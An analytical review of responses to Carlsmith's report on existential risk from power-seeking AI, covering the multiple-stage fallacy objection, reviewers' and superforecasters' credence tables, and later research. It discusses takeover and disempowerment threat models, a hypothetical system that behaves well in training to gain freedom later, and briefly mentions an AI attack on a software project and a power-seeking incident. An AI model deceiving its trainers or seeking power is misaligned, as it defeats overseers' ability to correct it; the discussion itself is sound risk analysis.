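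But the date of arrival also affects the later premises, so 9.9% is not a proper update either. Carlsmith chose his 40% for Alignment difficulty without knowing when APS systems would arrive, and noted that "50 years is a long time" to make progress on alignment. If they arrive after only five, researchers have had far less time. Developers are also still using the kind of machine learning that made him most pessimistic. Early arrival also leaves more years before 2070 in which something can go wrong. Carlsmith said that his numbers would rise if he assumed that sufficiently advanced systems would be developed, and Soares would give humanity much better odds if artificial general intelligence came after 2070.

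There are also reasons to lower the later credences. The systems that have arrived may only just clear Carlsmith's low bar for APS systems. If much more dangerous systems are still many years away, researchers can learn from the present ones. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith said he expected years of useful experiments on real APS systems, along with growing help from AI tools. So whether early arrival makes the later premises more probable depends largely on how soon systems that could overpower humanity follow the first APS systems. A shorter gap strengthens the case for raising the later credences.

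### The multiple-stage objection

Critics have also challenged the method of multiplying six credences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the mistake of making a conclusion look improbable by splitting it into many steps and giving each a moderate probability. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, argued that this mistake largely produced Carlsmith's estimate. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to choose numbers near 50%. With *n* steps, that pushes the result towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

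Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the right answer if they are correct, but people misjudge them because they fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier steps had come true. Soares's example is the forecaster Nate Silver, whose stage-by-stage analysis underestimated Donald Trump's chance of becoming the Republican nominee in 2016. A candidate who survives the early stages probably has some strength that will help him in the later ones. Similarly, if people have built dangerous AI systems and failed to make them safe, they may be generally bad at handling the problem, which makes the later premises more likely.

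Soares assigned 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises in Carlsmith's three-premise version, which gives a 77% chance of catastrophe. For the six premises he chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which gives 69%. He took the gap as evidence that even he had not fully corrected for the fallacy. But the number of steps explains little of his disagreement with Carlsmith. Changing it moved Soares's result by eight points, whereas the two men differ by more than 70 points on the same three steps. Carlsmith's estimate did not rise when he shortened the argument, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

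Soares also objected to the restatement in terms of safety. In that version, humanity survives if any one of several things goes right, so moderate credences raise the chance of survival. He thinks survival requires many things to go right. As an illustration, he supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture that takes alignment seriously. Credences of 50%, 75% and 60% in these conditions would give a 22.5% chance of survival.

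Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three conditions. For instance, a research community that was not especially competent could still solve an easy problem. If humanity had an even chance whenever at least one condition failed, its overall chance of survival would be much higher, at 61%. Soares's version therefore depends on the further claim that failure on any one condition is almost always fatal, which needs its own defence.

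The forecaster Eli Lifland, who also reviewed the report, proposed asking how likely humanity is to reach a safe state, in which nobody would go on to deploy AI systems that disempower humanity. He worried that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to picture one particular system taking over and to forget that every developer has to be prevented from building such a system. Carlsmith agreed that reaching a safe state matters and that he could have stressed it more. But he thought that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other questions, including human misuse of AI and disasters unrelated to it. Lifland answered that one could ask only which states are stable enough to prevent catastrophe. That question is useful for the long run, but humanity could also avoid catastrophe until 2070 without reaching a stable state, so the chance of reaching one by then differs from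 the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Carlsmith's main reply to the multiple-stage objection is that compressing an argument can hide how many things it requires. For example, if someone predicts that you will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, treating this as a single event makes it easy to overlook how improbable it is. He thinks AI catastrophe has at least two separate parts, the arrival of the systems and the resulting disaster, and that three premises are already close to the minimum. If one underlying factor links several premises, he would rather make that factor a premise and estimate it directly. But he doubts that the links are very strong, since the difficulty of alignment seems to have little to do with when AI arrives or how well institutions respond.

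The objection is most persuasive for High-impact failures and Disempowerment, because general incompetence could easily cause both. Carlsmith's credences for these two steps imply a 26% chance that AI will disempower humanity by 2070 if people can build APS systems, want them and find safe ones much harder to build. Readers can check for the fallacy by estimating that probability directly before they look at the two steps.

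## What reviewers, superforecasters and later researchers concluded

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to assign their own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises and explain where they disagreed with him. It posted the first ten reviews in December 2021, then added one by Lifland in October 2022 and one by the philosopher Ben Levinstein in July 2023. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public.

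Open Philanthropy chose some reviewers because they were known to be more pessimistic or more optimistic than Carlsmith, and others to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. It also told the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, that it would welcome reviews. When one reader expressed surprise at the lack of mainstream machine-learning researchers, the organisers replied that they would like more reviews from them but had not made this a priority. The twelve reviews help show where people disagree, but their average is a poor guide to expert opinion.

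The table lists the reviewers' credences, starting with the lowest overall estimate of existential catastrophe by 2070. Soares used the three-premise version of the argument, so most of his row is blank.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
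| Anonymous 2 (academic computer scientist) | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 (software engineer in AI research) | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
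| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | – | – | – | – | – | >77% |

The overall estimates run from one in five million to more than three in four, with a median of about 2.75%. Multiplying the median credences for each premise gives about 9%. The two results differ because the optimists doubted different premises. Wallace doubted that APS systems would arrive, Garfinkel doubted that alignment would be hard, and the anonymous engineer doubted that failures would be large. One low credence is enough to lower a reviewer's overall estimate, but it has little effect on the median for that premise.

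The reviewers disagree most about Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment. Thorstad's credences in those two premises alone make his total 200,000 times smaller than if he were certain of both. The reviewers disagree least about Incentives, which everyone but Thorstad put between 50% and 90%. Some of this agreement may be due to anchoring, since the reviewers had seen Carlsmith's numbers. Four of them gave the same 80% for Incentives as Carlsmith, and Leopold Aschenbrenner repeated three of Carlsmith's six credences.

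Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, chose his credences before looking at Carlsmith's. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that they gave 3%, or more like 4% once he raised his credence for High-impact failures, which he thought was too low. He was somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies, but considered the difference tiny compared with the uncertainty.

### Could competition keep misaligned systems in check?

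Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, thought stopping misaligned systems would be much easier than Carlsmith expected. He argued that the world already contains powerful agents with bad or indifferent aims, such as China and Amazon, and that they keep one another in check. He expected a misaligned AI to appear among many other AI systems, some of which people could use to defend networks or fight it directly. People could also cut off its computing power, if necessary by sending the US Navy to intercept shipments of chips. He thought AI could overcome these obstacles only if one system suddenly became far more capable than everything else, or if many systems deceived people for years in a correlated way.

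Carlsmith replied that competition among AI systems does not help people who can no longer compete. He imagined several very powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They might hold one another in check while humans lost all influence. The systems would not have to conspire, because if nobody knows how to build safe APS systems, everyone who builds one will build an unsafe one. He regarded cyber defence and control of chips mostly as temporary fixes.

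This answers the comparison with China and Amazon well, since both depend on human workers and compete with organisations of roughly similar ability. It does not show how long the temporary fixes would last. If they lasted long enough for researchers to find better ones, Aschenbrenner could be right in practice.

He also thought that societies were too cautious about new technology to let dangerous AI spread. In 2020, no country ran human challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. He thought such trials could have brought a vaccine forward by six months or more and given the country that ran them a huge advantage. Carlsmith agreed that such caution was encouraging, but pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new abilities, as an example of too little caution.

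Aschenbrenner's optimism about correction also explains his 50% for Catastrophe. He reasoned that if people would fight hard against an obviously malign AI, the AIs that do take over will probably have goals that are only slightly wrong. One might, for example, maximise GDP and neglect opera. Soares had warned that when the early steps of an argument come true, the later ones often become more likely, but Aschenbrenner's reasoning implies that a takeover would make the last step less likely. This reasoning depends on people being able to stop a takeover they dislike, and Carlsmith thought that in most worlds where AI disempowers humanity, people would have wanted to prevent it and failed. He also doubted that a world run to maximise GDP would be pleasant, because GDP pushed to an extreme would probably stop tracking human welfare.

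### Is power-seeking easy to train away?

In his answers to the same *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel put Alignment difficulty at 15% and named it as his main disagreement. He accepted that the best plan for most possible objectives includes harmful power-seeking, but he did not see why that would make power-seeking hard to avoid in training.

His simplest example is a toy car that can either start its engine or leave it off. Starting makes a huge number of journeys possible, so almost any randomly chosen objective would favour it. But if people penalise the car whenever it starts, it will soon stay off. Adding more speeds would give the car more options once it starts, but would not make it any harder to train the car to stay off.

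Garfinkel also imagined a robot whose trainers penalise many forms of violence and walking through the one door in the building marked as a fire exit. The robot learns to avoid only that particular door. In a new building it walks through fire exits but still doesn't hurt anyone, so it is misaligned without seeking power. Carlsmith found the example useful. He suspected that objectives of this kind, which restrict how a system acts, are less likely to lead to power-seeking than objectives to bring something about, and said his report should have been clearer about this.

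Real systems have to generalise much further than a toy car, but Garfinkel thought that only an enormous failure of generalisation could lead a personal assistant to try to seize power. He expected intermediate versions to make clumsy attempts at violence or manipulation, which people would notice and penalise. He was less sure about systems that plan, because they could work through the intermediate steps internally, where nobody would see them.

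Carlsmith's main worry was instead that trainers might reward good behaviour that came from bad reasoning. For example, a system that wanted above all to learn about science might behave well during training because it expected to have more freedom later. Rewarding that behaviour would also strengthen the reasoning behind it. He conceded that this was "a pretty specific kind of story" and that he would feel much better if he knew it would never happen.

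Both men expect good behaviour in training, so observing it cannot show which of them is right. Mythos 5's attack on a real software project is some evidence against Garfinkel's view. But people could see what the model had done, so they could train against it, and he would expect that training to work.

Garfinkel thought it an open question whether AI that kills everyone is more like exploding trousers or a crashing aeroplane. Anyone can make exploding trousers by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers produces them by accident, whereas aeroplanes will crash unless engineers take great care. Carlsmith liked the comparison and agreed that the outlook would be much better if power-seeking were not a natural way for AI systems to fail.

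### Understanding and warning

David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, suspected that people would need to understand AI systems' goals before they could build APS systems. If so, they would gain much of the knowledge needed for safety while learning to build them. He also doubted that developers would teach goals through anything as crude as training data. But he was pessimistic about what would happen if they did build unsafe systems, giving probabilities of 95% for High-impact failures and 75% for Disempowerment.

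Later developments have weakened this view. The best agents of 2026 plausibly qualify as APS systems, and their developers trained them on data and often cannot explain how they work. Setting Wallace's Timelines credence to 100% would raise his total from 2% to about 17%. Even that may be too low, because he probably relied on the same idea when he gave Alignment difficulty 30%. The same change would raise Aschenbrenner's total only to about 2% and Garfinkel's to a little over 1%, because their low totals come mostly from other premises. Aschenbrenner himself later abandoned his long timelines, arguing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was plausible by 2027.

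When Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, reviewed Carlsmith's report, his median estimate for the arrival of APS systems was 2030. He argued that much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots, and that there are many ways suitable ones could fail to occur. Soares gave one reason in his review: an AI capable of doing trillions of dollars of damage may already be close to being able to take over, which leaves little room for a huge failure that people survive. He also expected people to ignore such a warning, much as they did not ban gain-of-function research after Covid-19.

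The cybersecurity incidents of 2026 don't resolve Kokotajlo's objection, because a suitable warning would have to be alarming enough to get companies and governments to make large sacrifices.

Kokotajlo's credences multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. He worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and thought people should give at least some weight to pessimists' views, so he may not have trusted the product. He could also have been counting disasters in which one of the premises is false. For most of the others, the stated total is the rounded product of their credences.

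### The superforecasters

The reviewers mostly came from circles that already discussed AI risk. Open Philanthropy also paid the company Good Judgment $231,000 for a review by its superforecasters, who are chosen for their accuracy on short-range questions. The FTX Future Fund had started this project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

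Twenty-one superforecasters reviewed the report and made their forecasts alone. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other superforecasters could join. It reopened the questions for a final round in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's last forecasts. The next table compares the results with Carlsmith's credences and the medians of the twelve reviews, excluding blank answers.

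| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Reviewers' median | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 57.5% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 40% |
| Product of the rows above | 5.1% | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall estimate | 5% | 2.75% | 1% |

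The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their numbers imply a 42% chance, twice his 21%, that people will be able to build APS systems, want them, and find safe ones much harder to build. But they expected people to cope. Their medians imply about a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 and only a 0.5% chance that AI disempowers humanity. Most of the gap between the superforecasters and the reviewers comes from the chance of disempowerment given such damage, which the superforecasters put at 5%, a tenth of the reviewers' median.

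The superforecasters' overall estimate of 1% is about five times the product of their medians for the separate questions, so "the superforecasters' estimate" could refer to either number. The gap does not show that any of them made a mistake, because medians from separate questions need not multiply to the median overall estimate.

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about AGI in general. They put 40% on AGI by 2070 and, if it came by then, 6% on an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these estimates imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200. This is compatible with the estimate of 1% by 2070, because the period is much longer and the catastrophe does not have to follow Carlsmith's six steps. It is harder to see why they considered APS systems twice as likely as AGI by 2070. Carlsmith pointed out that the two definitions differ, but he was not sure that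 this was enough to explain the gap.

### Why Carlsmith updated only somewhat

Carlsmith lowered his estimate a little in response, without giving a new figure. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him much. He was unsure how far to defer to their numbers alone, especially on long-range questions, where they have less of a track record. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would rate the risk lower than he did. He also saw little reason to defer to forecasters on Catastrophe, which he regarded as largely a question of ethics.

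But Carlsmith recognised that good forecasters may succeed because of how they weigh considerations, which is hard to convey in a written argument. He also accepted that lower estimates should make him less worried if higher ones would have made him more worried. That is a reason to update somewhat, even if none of the arguments persuaded him.

Superforecasters have a poor record on the speed of AI progress. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) recalled that in 2022 superforecasters expected the largest training runs to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $100 million in 2030. Cotra's 2020 report had predicted billion-dollar runs by 2025. This weakens the general case for deferring to superforecasters on AI. But those who reviewed Carlsmith's report were not sceptical about Timelines, and the error does not show that they were wrong about whether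 people could contain a dangerous system.

A similar disagreement appeared in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a separate forecasting project. Participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median estimate was about 2% among superforecasters and 12% among domain experts. Some experts still disagreed strongly with the superforecasters after the two groups had argued about it.

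### Later research

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for evidence where the reviewers had mostly given judgements. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, drew on Carlsmith for her outline of the argument. Timelines, Disempowerment and Catastrophe appear in it almost unchanged. She concentrated on the ground that Alignment difficulty covers and divided it into three claims:

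- Specification gaming: a system exploits a flawed proxy, as in the boat race. Hadshar found strong evidence for this, including harm from deployed systems. One healthcare program used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. Because less money is spent on Black patients, it rated them as healthier than equally sick white patients.
- Goal misgeneralisation: a system learns the wrong goal in training, as in the maze with the green arrows. The examples were few, open to interpretation and harmless in themselves.
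- Power-seeking: Hadshar found no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power, and relied on conceptual arguments and formal proofs.

She concluded that the evidence did not justify great confidence either that misaligned power-seeking poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. This fits badly with Thorstad's estimate of one in five million and, to a lesser extent, with Soares's credences of 95%. Her interviews can't support a much stronger conclusion, because she spoke to only six researchers, all of whom worked on existential risk from AI, and several said that experiments were only a small part of their reason for concern. Since 2023, the AISI incident has added a public example of modest power-seeking to the evidence.

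Philosophers now cite Carlsmith alongside Bostrom, Omohundro and Yudkowsky for the view that AI systems may seek power and cause a catastrophe. Thorstad asked in his review for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, and the chapter version of Carlsmith's argument is one of the main arguments he criticizes in his 2026 paper.

It is less clear whether the report affected Open Philanthropy's spending. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky wrote that Open Philanthropy staff had told him that the reports by Cotra and Carlsmith represented the organisation's view, and that his own institute should expect funding decisions to start from roughly those beliefs. He considered the 5% estimate far too low and invited insiders to correct him.

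One researcher whose group had received Open Philanthropy grants agreed that the organisation's view around 2020 was that the risk of ruin was roughly 10%. But he thought this made little difference to grants for technical research, because funders prefer to prepare for scenarios with higher risk and earlier AI, which they have more chance of influencing. Another commenter believed that most staff working on AI grants put the risk higher than Carlsmith did. These are recollections, and nobody in the exchange traced a particular grant or refusal to Carlsmith's number.

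People who work on these risks now often give estimates well above Carlsmith's original 5%. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, surveyed attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%.

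That figure is not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because the question covered 30 more years and every possible cause, and some respondents noted that disempowerment need not be a catastrophe. People who attend such a meeting have usually already decided that the risks are serious, and one critic complained that the organisers had invited attendees partly because they shared a set of beliefs. The survey provides no evidence that Carlsmith's report influenced the answers. When the organisers asked which dangers deserved more resources, 43 of the 59 chose the danger of people using AI to seize power, which Carlsmith's argument leaves out. On average, respondents slightly favoured spending less on preventing takeover by misaligned AI.
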